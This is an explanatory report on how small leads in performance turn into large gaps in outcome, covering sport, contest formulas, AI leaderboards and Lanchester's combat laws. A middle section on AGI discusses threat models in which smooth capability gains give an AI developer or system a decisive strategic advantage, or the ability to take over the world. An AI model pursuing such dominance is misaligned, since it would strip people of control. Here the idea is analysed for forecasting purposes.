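# When a small lead in performance becomes a large gap in impact

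## What counts as a lead, what counts as a gap, and how to compare them

In many contests and markets, rewards do not rise in proportion to performance. A runner, firm or army that is slightly better than a rival may win slightly more, several times as much, or everything. In the extreme case, called winner-take-all, the best competitor gets all or nearly all of the reward, however small the margin. Economists, military theorists and scholars of technology have each explained part of why this happens. In artificial intelligence, a handful of developers are now months apart, and people disagree about how much those months matter.

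The men's 100 metres final at the 2024 Paris Olympics is about as pure a case of winner-take-all as sport offers. McAlister (2024), in *Noah Lyles wins Olympic men's 100m gold in photo finish*, gives the times: 9.784 seconds for Lyles, of the United States, and 9.789 for Kishane Thompson, of Jamaica. Thompson took 0.05% longer. World Athletics (2024), the sport's governing body, had set aside US$50,000 for each gold medallist in Paris and put off prizes for silver and bronze until 2028. The race report, also by World Athletics (2024), put all eight finishers within 0.12 seconds, so the last man home was 1.2% slower than Lyles and got exactly as much from the prize fund as Thompson did. (A silver medal has a value of its own, of course.)

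A *lead* is the amount by which one competitor is ahead in performance. An *impact gap* is the difference in what competitors obtain, such as wins, users, profit, or power. Lyles's lead was five thousandths of a second, and the impact gap was $50,000.

### Choosing the measures

A lead can be a ratio, a difference in score or a length of time. Ratios suit scales with a true zero, such as seconds, dollars or tonnes, but many test scores have no true zero. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) sets the scale of its mathematics index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. As a ratio, GPT-5's lead is 15%, but that percentage is meaningless because it depends on which two numbers Epoch AI chose. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the same answers would have produced a 67% lead.

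A lead is often easier to interpret when it is measured in time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the general capabilities index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. A reader who has never seen the index can still understand four months. But the number of months depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can train towards questions they can see. The amount of progress in a month also varies. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, models that reason step by step before answering improved two to three times as fast as models that do not, so a four-month lag among reasoning models spans more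 capability than the same lag did before such models existed.

Outcomes also need to be measured with care. Win rates and market shares are easy to calculate, but they can't exceed 100%, so a competitor that already wins 98 games in 100 can improve enormously and gain at most two more wins per 100. Profit can be negative, which makes the ratio between two competitors' profits meaningless. Power has no agreed unit, so anyone measuring it has to use something narrower, such as territory held.

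A technology with a large lead can also lose money. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and then sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, studies past technologies for clues about how AI may develop. It measures a jump in performance by how many years early the progress arrived. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new version reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace. They took five, so the jump is 95 years.

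The size of the lead in years then depends on the curve drawn through the earlier points. If ship size was growing linearly or exponentially, the Great Eastern arrived about 400 years early. But the warships that Grace uses as a stand-in for all ships were growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which gets steeper until it shoots up without limit, and against that curve the ship was 11 or 13 years early. Anthropic had the same problem when it checked whether its models were improving faster than before. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the recent trend was 4.28 times as steep as the earlier one if the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.6, and 1.86 times if it was placed at Opus 4.5.

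The choice of unit matters as much. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a human. Its estimate was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. That increase is larger than all previous AI progress when measured in minutes, but it is about 1.3 doublings. The contrast is starker for nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) estimates that they advanced explosive energy per unit of weight by roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence for this weak.

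### Amplification

To compare a lead with an impact gap, both have to be ratios. *Amplification* is the logarithm of the outcome ratio divided by the logarithm of the performance ratio:

amplification = log(outcome ratio) ÷ log(performance ratio)

When amplification is 1, outcomes are proportional to performance. Above 1, the outcome gap is larger than the lead, and below 1 it is smaller. If outcomes follow performance raised to some power r, amplification is r. A 10% lead then gives an outcome ratio of 1.1 to the power r.

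| r | Outcome ratio from a 10% lead | Leader's share if two rivals split everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 72% |
| 50 | 117 | 99% |

Squaring has little effect on a 10% lead. The exponent r must be about 7 for that lead to double the outcome, and about 24 to multiply it by ten. Much of what follows is about where exponents that high might come from.

The Netflix Prize, launched in 2006, offered $1 million for a better way to predict customers' film ratings. The winning entry improved on Netflix's own system by 10.06%, and Netflix said this doubled customers' satisfaction with its recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009). A performance ratio of 1.1006 and an outcome ratio of 2 give an amplification of 7.2. But the contest scored entries on prediction error, and cutting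 error by 10.06% is a performance ratio of 1.112, which lowers the amplification to 6.5. Both figures are only as reliable as Netflix's claim that satisfaction doubled, and a doubling is hard to define because satisfaction has no obvious zero.

Amplification is not usable when the loser gets nothing, because the outcome ratio is then infinite. It is also unreliable when the lead is tiny. If the silver medal in Paris had paid $25,000, amplification would have been about 1,360, and changing the margin by a thousandth of a second would have changed that figure by more than 200. For very close contests, it is better to state the lead and the gap separately. A high amplification also does not prove that the lead caused the gap. A firm with a slightly better product and ten times the sales may also have had lower prices or an earlier start.

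### Three routes from a small lead to a large gap

In a *steep contest*, rivals meet head to head, and the rules or physics of the encounter heavily favour the stronger side. The exponent r is high. It appears explicitly in contest success functions, the formulas that turn strengths into chances of winning.

With *rank and reach*, the reward depends on a competitor's position, or on how many customers a single seller can serve, rather than on the size of the lead. Netflix paid its $1 million prize by rank. After almost three years of work, two teams tied under the rules, which rounded scores to four digits and gave ties to the earlier entry. The winning team had submitted its entry 20 minutes before its rival.

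With *feedback over time*, a gap at one point increases the lead later. Suppose a 10% lead lets a firm grow by 40% a year while its rival grows by 30%. After one year the ratio between them is 1.18, and amplification measured from the original lead is 1.8. After ten years the ratio is 2.3 and amplification is 8.8. Any figure for amplification through feedback therefore needs a date.

Real cases combine more than one route from a small lead to a large gap. A slightly better product may win far more early customers than its rivals, and those customers' money then pays for the next improvement.

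### Steep curves and true jumps

The word "jump" can mean either a steep but continuous response or a true discontinuity. In a continuous response, however steep, the impact gap shrinks to nothing as the lead does. With r at 50, a 10% lead brings 117 times the outcome, but a 0.1% lead brings only 5% more. In a true discontinuity, the gap stays large however small the lead is. Any margin the finish-line camera could detect was worth the whole $50,000.

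Even when the payout is a step like that one, uncertainty about who will win makes the expected payout a slope. Thompson had run 9.77 seconds earlier in the season. That was 0.04 seconds faster than Lyles had ever run before the final, a difference eight times the margin by which Thompson then lost. Anyone estimating the two men's expected winnings that morning would have given each a substantial share of the prize.

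Fast but steady progress can look like a sudden jump to people living through it. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), the AI researcher Andy Jones writes that chess programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In the Elo rating system, the difference between two players' points determines their expected score. Jones writes that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. The change would be somewhat slower under the standard Elo formula, where a 500-point gain by the computer takes the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%, and a swing from 90% to 10% needs some 760 points, or about fifteen years. Still, grandmasters went from usually winning to usually losing within a career, although AI Impacts found no jump in the best chess program's rating worth more than ten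 years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

Thresholds also turn gradual progress into abrupt change. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually, as Grace recounts, but their speed didn't matter for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop flight across in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

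### Smooth progress in AI and abrupt shifts in power

Suppose an AI developer starts with a rival 10% ahead of it and gains 1% on that rival every month. After about nineteen months the developer is 10% ahead, and a plot of capability would show nothing unusual along the way. If each side's share of the outcome is proportional to the square of its capability, the developer's share rises from 45% to 55%. If the exponent, r, is 50 instead of 2, its share rises from under 1% to over 99%.

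So evidence about jumps in capability answers only part of the question. The most systematic evidence comes from AI Impacts, which examined 38 technological trends according to the project's main page (37 by Grace's opening count). Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, meaning at least a century of progress at once and a clear break from the earlier trend. They include the Great Eastern, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this rate is a loose upper bound. By that standard, progress is usually smooth, though 20 of the 38 trends contained a jump of ten years or more, and Grace came to think discontinuities were more common than she had supposed. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

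But ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AI Impacts would not count that as a discontinuity, but a seven-month lead could be decisive in a steep enough contest. It is unclear whether this one was, because Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Spending on the search had risen at the same time.

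AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be an exception to the historical pattern. It finds none of them convincing but leaves the question open.

Most of the eleven arguments concern the technology. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes in a short period of evolution, as their brains grew larger, so AI might leap as well. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at, and that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it. Intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, but people have invented many simple things and large jumps have stayed rare. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero may have been a jump, which the group had not investigated, but one case would not change the odds much.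 The first AGI might "start high" on some new measure, as the first aeroplane was already forty feet wide. AI Impacts replies that any measure people care about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would have a history from before AGI. Finally, a machine that must match people at every skill before it replaces them will by then be far better than they are at some. But people can usually make use of those skills sooner, as drivers already do with navigation.

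The remaining arguments bear more directly on impact. Once developers have one AGI, they can run many copies of it, especially on the hardware that trained it. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player that spreads to millions of machines and replaces a slightly worse one on each. The group concedes that copying may enlarge an existing jump but finds it hard to see how copying could start one. Self-improvement is a feedback loop, and most feedback loops die out, but the group would change its mind if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth.

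An AI's value might rise suddenly when it passes human level. This seems less likely across the whole economy, because people vary in skill and tasks vary in difficulty, so there is no single human level to pass. That argument seems weaker for any one task. In ArnoldIT's retelling, for example, Jones used to spend much of the working day at Anthropic answering questions, and Claude overtook Jones at it within six months.

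The payoff-threshold argument is the closest to this report's subject. It holds that capability might rise smoothly while economic value, or the ability to take over the world, jumps. AI Impacts responds that if a gun that fires at 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as a slightly slower one, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, so neither they nor their customers would see a jump in value for money. AI Impacts calls this response theoretical and offers nuclear weapons as partial support, since they were not clearly cheaper per unit of explosive power.

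The reply works for value net of cost, but the cost of gaining power isn't subtracted from the power gained. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, and regardless of that cost, it was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit world domination, arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. That follows if power tracks capability closely. But if small gains in capability bring large gains in power, or if a lead helps the leader get further ahead, continuous progress could also produce a decisive advantage. The survey cannot rule this out, because none of its trends tracks how wealth, sales or power was divided between rivals.

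## Turning a difference in skill into a chance of winning

In a head-to-head contest, we can measure how performance turns into winnings by counting who wins. Statisticians, economists and chess federations use nearly the same curve to convert a lead into the stronger side's chance of winning. The curve's steepness is the contest's *decisiveness*, the exponent r from the previous section.

### One number for each competitor

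The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 that every competitor has a single positive number, its strength, and that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

chance that A beats B = a ÷ (a + b)

A competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 at odds of 3 to 1, or three times in four. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

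The Elo system from chess is the same model on a logarithmic scale, which turns ratios of strength into differences in rating:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the rating gap, a win counts as 1, and a draw counts as half. A gap of 35 points gives an expected score of 55%, 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

After every game, chess federations adjust a player's rating by a constant times the difference between the player's actual and expected scores. If the constant is 20, a player with an expected score of 64% gains about 7 points by winning and loses about 13 by losing. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous AI models, instead fits all its ratings at once. Its team had found that Elo ratings updated after each vote depend heavily on the order of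 the votes, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026).

### Tullock's ratio form

A rating only summarises past results. To predict what another million dollars or another thousand soldiers would do, the formula needs a strength that someone can measure outside the contest. The economist Gordon Tullock, who was studying lobbying, used one in 1980. If two sides commit x and y,

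chance that x wins = x^r ÷ (x^r + y^r)

Tullock's formula gives the same curve as Elo's. If each side's rating is 400 × r × log₁₀(strength), the gap D between sides of strength x and y is 400 × r × log₁₀(x/y). Then 10^(D/400) equals (x/y)^r, and substituting this into Elo's formula gives Tullock's. The shares for a 10% lead in the previous section can therefore be read as chances of winning, and each corresponds to a rating gap.

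| Decisiveness (r) | Chance that a 10% lead wins | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 17 points |
| 2 | 55% | 33 points |
| 10 | 72% | 166 points |
| 50 | 99% | 828 points |

An Elo rating already includes the effect of r, because strength in Bradley and Terry's model corresponds to x^r. A 100-point gap therefore gives the stronger player a 64% chance of winning, whatever the game, but it doesn't show how much better that player is by any outside measure. In a game that is mostly luck, a 100-point gap may require an enormous difference in skill.

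Luck is also the usual explanation for r. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, show that Tullock's formula follows if each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor with a particular distribution. The less that factor varies, the higher r is. As r falls to zero, the contest becomes a lottery, and as r rises without limit, the stronger side always wins, as in an all-pay auction.

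When the winner takes everything both sides brought, r = 1 is a natural dividing line. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls such contests "rich-rewarding" when r is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. Suppose one side has 110 and the other has 100. At r = 1, the richer side wins 52.4% of the time and ends with 110 on average, the same as it started with. Its average is 115 at r = 2 and 107.5 at r = 0.5.

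### Ratios or differences

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that Tullock's formula leaves nothing to a side that commits nothing, however little its opponent commits. In real wars a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because the victor has to find and extract the spoils. Hirshleifer proposed a curve that depends on the difference between the two efforts:

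chance that x wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

With k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing against 100 units still has a 1.8% chance of winning, or gets 1.8% of the prize if it can be divided, so surrender is sometimes sensible. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first does best by spending about 66, and the second by spending nothing and keeping 6.7% of the prize. Under the ratio form, an outcome in which one side spends nothing could never be stable.

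The two formulas also differ in when extra effort helps most. In the difference form, an additional unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning most when the two sides are level, which Hirshleifer thought truer to military experience. In the ratio form, the gain is largest while the side is still behind. At r = 3, for example, it is largest when the side has 79% of its opponent's strength and a one-in-three chance of winning.

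One way to choose between the ratio and difference forms is to ask whether the chance of winning should change if both sides become ten times as large. In the difference form with k at 0.04, 110 units beat 100 about 60% of the time, and 1,100 beat 1,000 about 98% of the time. The ratio form gives the same chance in both cases. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information and weapons that don't wear out, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. The difference form is the right one for a score that is already logarithmic, such as an Elo rating, and the only one available for a score with no true zero.

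Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions lead to each formula. The main assumption is that a contest between two parties depends only on those two parties' efforts. Together with some milder conditions, this means that a side making effort x against effort y wins with probability f(x) ÷ (f(x) + f(y)), for some increasing function f. If multiplying both efforts by the same number must leave the chances unchanged, f has to be a power, x^r. The proof in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) uses the fact that no other continuous function has this property. If adding the same amount to both efforts must leave the chances unchanged, the result is Hirshleifer's curve.

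These axioms justify the shape of the curve but put no limit on r, so we can't infer from them whether a small lead will matter a little or a lot. They also treat both sides alike, which is wrong if one has a built-in advantage such as a defensive position. The usual fix is to multiply each side's term by a weight. If the defender's weight is double the attacker's, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength for an even chance when r is 1, but only 7% more than the defender's strength when r is 10.

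### What repetition does

A side that wins 55% of single games wins about 61% of best-of-seven series and about 84% of best-of-101 series. Longer series favor the stronger side more because luck tends to average out. For rivals who are nearly level, a series of n games multiplies decisiveness by about 0.8 times the square root of n, which is roughly 2 for seven games and 8 for 101. Doubling the decisiveness of a series therefore takes four times as many games.

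This calculation assumes that the games are independent. If a team's best player misses the whole series, the bad luck affects every game and doesn't average out. The calculation also assumes that the side with the most wins takes the whole prize. A firm with a 55% chance of winning each of ten thousand separate customers ends up with very nearly 55% of them, because repetition makes its share more predictable but not larger.

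Making many attempts also gives the leader little advantage if only the best one counts. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run research trials and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. Every trial has the same chance of producing that idea, so a firm with 110 trials beats one with 100 only 52% of the time. The chances of winning follow Tullock's formula with r = 1, even though the patent is winner-take-all.

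### Estimating decisiveness from results

Estimating r requires only a measure of each side's strength before the contest and a record of who won. If sides with a 20% advantage win 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5, and r is log 1.5 ÷ log 1.2, or 2.2. The formula then predicts that sides with a 50% advantage will win 71% of the time, which can be tested on a second group of contests. With more data, r can be estimated as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the odds plotted against the logarithm of the strength ratio.

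The records have to link the competitors to each other. If one group has never lost to the rest, the best-fitting skill gap between them is infinite. A subtler problem is that competitors adjust their effort to the results so far. When Jia and colleagues compared contest formulas on NBA basketball games, they removed every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches rest their best players once a game is safe. They also removed games after 31 March, when some teams already know their final standing and may stop trying.

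*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that the probit, a difference form in which luck follows a normal distribution, fitted these games best. It also reviews studies of baseball and of people's judgements in which the probit was barely distinguishable from the logistic curve behind Elo. The choice matters little for close rivals. If each player's performance varies with a standard deviation of 200 points, the probit gives a 400-point favourite a 92% chance of winning, and Elo gives 91%. But at 800 points, the underdog's chance is 0.2% under the probit and 1% under Elo, so it is worth trying both when estimating the odds of a big upset.

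Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002) estimates how much numbers matter in war (results reproduced in Jia and Skaperdas). It analyses battles fought between 1600 and 1973, using a database in which military historians had scored each side's leadership, morale, surprise and other qualities. Attackers outnumbered defenders by 2.2 to 1 on average. An increase in that ratio from 2.2 to 3.2 went with a rise of 5 percentage points in the attacker's chance of winning, with the other factors held constant. Superior leadership went with a rise of 45 percentage points, while technology had no clear effect.

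The 5-point figure implies an r of only about 0.5, provided attackers won between 30% and 70% of the time. At that value, doubling an army's size would turn an even chance into 59%. The true r is probably higher, because commanders who attack with few troops often have some other advantage, which makes troop numbers look less important than they are. The historians also knew who had won when they scored the leaders, although Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this did not bias the scores severely. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, tried to avoid such problems by estimating contest formulas from battles in virtual worlds. Hwang fitted a formula that contains both the ratio and the difference forms, and the ratio form did well on seventeenth-century European battles.

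### Where one number is not enough

Bradley and Terry's model cannot represent cycles. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, as might happen if each player's style gave one of the others trouble. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every match. Checking head-to-head records, where they exist, avoids this error.

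Cycles are rare among chatbots. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024, and formulas that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than formulas that don't. The paper also compared each pair's direct results with the results implied by the two models' scores against everyone else, and found that decisiveness varies with the pair. For instance, those scores implied that Llama 3 70B would win 60.3% of the votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, excluding ties, but it won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

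Across the whole set, votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models, enough to raise a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. This is probably because near-copies share most of their quirks, so a vote between them depends on the few things that one does better. The estimate for versions falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win.

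When ties are possible, the same expected score can also come from very different records. A player with an expected score of 64% might win 64 of 100 games and lose 36, or win 28, draw 72 and lose none. A challenger who needs just one win is much more likely to get it against the first player.

### Reading a gap on an AI leaderboard

Like Epoch AI's indexes, leaderboard ratings have no true zero, so only the gap between two ratings matters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. For example, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) sets the rating of an early version of GPT-4 at 1000, while *RSI Arena* (2026) sets the average rating of its models at 1000.

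Arena's chart of the best text models at each price includes models as recent as September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 1506 points and GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 1475. The 31-point gap gives Fable an expected score of 54%. If 35% of votes are ties, as Bakshi and colleagues found for unrelated models, then about 37% of voters prefer Fable's answer and 28% prefer GLM's. Fable costs $40 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes and generates) and GLM costs $0.21. Fable's expected score is 75% against gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI with 1317 points.

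Very small gaps are mostly noise. Claude Opus 4.6 is one point below Fable, which implies that voters would prefer Fable 50.1% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take nearly half a million direct votes between the two.

The rate is also partly hypothetical. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena's default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025. *RSI Arena* explains that on a style-adjusted scale, a 100-point gap means 64% of votes only when the two answers don't differ in style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, and models had an edge if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation, so Arena adjusted the ratings for both effects. The new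 votes also leaned towards coding and harder requests, which shifted the mix of tasks behind the ratings.

That mix matters because a model's rating on one task may not carry over to another. Arena keeps separate rankings for areas such as web development and search, and in June 2026 it added one for agents, which uses signals such as retries and users' disapproval. A buyer should start with the ranking closest to their intended use.

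Even on the right task, a preference rate doesn't show how useful either model is. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts a vote that both answers are bad as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two good ones. The rate also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was. Suppose two models do equally well on 90 questions out of 100, where voters split evenly, and only the first can solve the other ten. The first model gets 55% of the votes, a rating gap of 35 points. A model whose answers are slightly better worded on every question could get the same 55%. Someone who only asks the ten hard questions would find the first model indispensable, but might never notice the better wording.

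## When Lanchester's square law applies to combat and when it does not

Contest success functions give a side's chance of winning but do not model the fighting. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described the fighting with a pair of equations, one for each side's losses. He derived the square law from them, which states that a force's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. Under this law, a small lead in numbers decides who wins and substantially reduces the winner's losses. Military analysts still build simulations on Lanchester's equations and have recently applied the square law to drones, though most tests on real battles have failed to confirm the law.

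### Deriving the square law

Suppose two forces of size A and B fire at each other in plain view. Each member of A disables a members of B per hour, and each member of B disables b members of A. Each force's losses then depend only on how many enemies are firing:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so the left-hand sides are equal:

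aA × dA/dt = bB × dB/dt

The left side is half the rate at which aA² changes, and the right side is half the rate at which bB² changes. The two quantities fall at the same speed, so the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant aA² − bB² is positive, A wins because B reaches zero first. Here A and B are the sizes of the two forces, and a and b are the rates at which each side's fighters eliminate opponents. Setting B to zero gives the number of A's survivors, √(A₀² − (b/a)B₀²), where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. When 1,000 fighters meet 800 equally good ones, √(1,000,000 − 640,000) = 600 survive. The larger side loses 400 and the smaller loses 800, so a lead of 1.25 to 1 produces a loss ratio of 2 to 1, an amplification of 3.1 (ln 2 / ln 1.25).

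Numbers count twice because extra fighters add fire and also give the enemy more targets, so each fighter lasts longer. A better rifle only adds fire. A force with half its opponent's numbers needs four times the quality to be evenly matched, and a force with a third of the numbers needs nine times. "Quality" here means the ratio a/b, which includes protection. Fighters who shoot twice as fast and are half as easy to hit have four times the quality, which makes up for being outnumbered two to one.

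Lanchester used the law to argue for concentrating forces. If an army of 1,000 fights an equal army in two halves of 500, one after the other, it has 866 soldiers left after beating the first half and 707 after beating the second.

### Deriving the linear law

Now suppose that each side knows only the general area the enemy occupies and shells all of it. A shell does more damage when more people are in the area, so a force's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

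dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one equation by the other gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB is constant. If the fighters are equally effective, both sides now lose the same number, and a force of 1,000 that wipes out a force of 800 has 200 left.

One-on-one fighting also follows the linear law, but for a different reason. If soldiers with swords meet in a narrow pass, the larger army's extra men have to wait their turn, so the two sides lose men in the ratio b to a however many are waiting. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient hand weapons and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

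Lanchester's square law, rather than his linear law, applies when every surviving fighter can always find a live target and shoot at it. It fails in a series of duels because the surplus fighters have no one to attack. It also fails under area fire, where all the fighters can shoot, but more of their shells hit empty ground as enemy numbers fall.

| The winner's starting lead | Share of its force left, square law | Share of its force left, linear law |
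|---|---|---|
| 1% in numbers | 14% | 1% |
| 10% in quality | 30% | 9% |
| 10% in numbers | 42% | 9% |
| 10% in both | 50% | 17% |
| 25% in numbers | 60% | 20% |

Under the square law, two equal forces destroy each other, but a side with a 1% numerical lead wins with 14% of its force left. These figures assume that the losing side fights to the last man. If a force of 800 facing 1,000 withdraws after losing a fifth of its troops, it still has 640, and the larger force has 877. The equations also leave out luck, so the side with the slightest advantage always wins. That is equivalent to infinite decisiveness, whereas the battle records in the previous section implied a decisiveness of about 0.5 for troop numbers.

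### Iwo Jima

The best-known evidence for the square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, which Stymfal (2022) repeated in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*. The Americans began with 54,000 troops and added 19,000 within a week, against 21,500 Japanese. American casualties were recorded daily, but the only figures for the Japanese are their starting number and the near-zero number remaining after 36 days.

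From these figures Engel calculated that each Japanese soldier caused 0.0544 casualties a day and each American 0.0106, so the dug-in defenders were about five times as effective. Engel then plotted predicted American strength against actual strength and judged by eye that the two matched. Stymfal calculated an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit.

But this was an easy test because a model had to match only one side's daily numbers. The linear law scored 0.90, many laws with other exponents scored at least as high, and a wide range of them exceeded 0.99. Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, repeats another criticism, that Engel used the same data to estimate the killing rates and to test the law.

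The fit also can't show whether extra troops save lives, which is the law's most important prediction. At Engel's rates, the first 54,000 Americans would have lost about 31,000 men without reinforcements, while all 73,000 fighting from the start would have lost about 19,000. The Americans actually lost about 21,000. Yet Stymfal notes that for the first four days the front line was too short for a larger force to help.

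### Tests on many battles

A better test is to take many battles in which both sides' losses are known and plot the logarithm of the loss ratio (enemy losses divided by own losses) against the logarithm of the force ratio (own numbers divided by enemy numbers). While losses are still modest, the slope should be 1 under the square law and 0 under the linear law. It should be −1 under the logarithmic law, in which each side loses a fixed share of its own force, however large the enemy is. Stymfal's examples of the logarithmic law include armies losing most of their men to disease.

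Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, ran this regression on 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most lasting two or three days. The slope was −0.59, which means that a side with twice its opponent's numbers tended to lose about 50% more men than its opponent, though the points were widely scattered. D. Willard had earlier found slopes between −0.27 and −0.87 for battles from 1618 to 1905.

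This may be partly because commanders bring large forces to difficult jobs, such as attacking a fortified hill. When Fain replaced troop numbers with a score that also covered weapons, terrain, morale and leadership, the slope rose to 0.47, about halfway between the linear and square laws. Fain admitted that this stretched Lanchester's idea. In attacks on fortifications, the square law better fitted the attackers' losses, while the linear law better fitted the defenders' losses. That makes sense if the defenders could see the attackers but the attackers knew only roughly where the defenders were.

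According to Johnson, H. K. Weiss found in 1966 that the larger side lost relatively few men in small battles of the American Civil War, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides, the larger side tended to lose more. In *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, a study of the same war, Kirkpatrick (2021) found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged.

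That is a slope of 1, so Kirkpatrick's finding supports Lanchester's equations for the troops who are fighting. The size of the whole army can therefore be a poor guide to losses. If an army of 1,000 gets only 600 men into action against 800, it loses four men for every three it disables. The finding is informative only if the numbers engaged can be estimated without using the losses they caused.

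Napoleonic battles don't show the saving in lives that the square law predicts for the larger force either. In *Butcher's Bills*, Hickman (2023) analysed two sets of 945 and 823 engagements between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815. Superior numbers were associated with victory, but also with higher casualties.

### Kursk, the Ardennes and the case against the law

The Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes have daily figures for both sides, which makes them a much harder test of Lanchester's laws than Iwo Jima. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) found that none of the square, linear and logarithmic laws fitted the data well or was consistently better than the others. When Lucas and John Dinges counted only the units fighting at Kursk each day, the linear law fitted best, with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.29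 for the square law.

Earlier studies of the Ardennes campaign disagreed. Jerome Bracken found in 1995 that the linear law fitted best. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), Fricker used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005), Hung, Yang and colleagues improved the square law's fit by adding a factor for attack and defence and letting the roles switch partway through. Lucas and Turkes explain the disagreement by showing that many combinations of exponents and killing rates fit about equally well, so a small change in method can change which one fits best.

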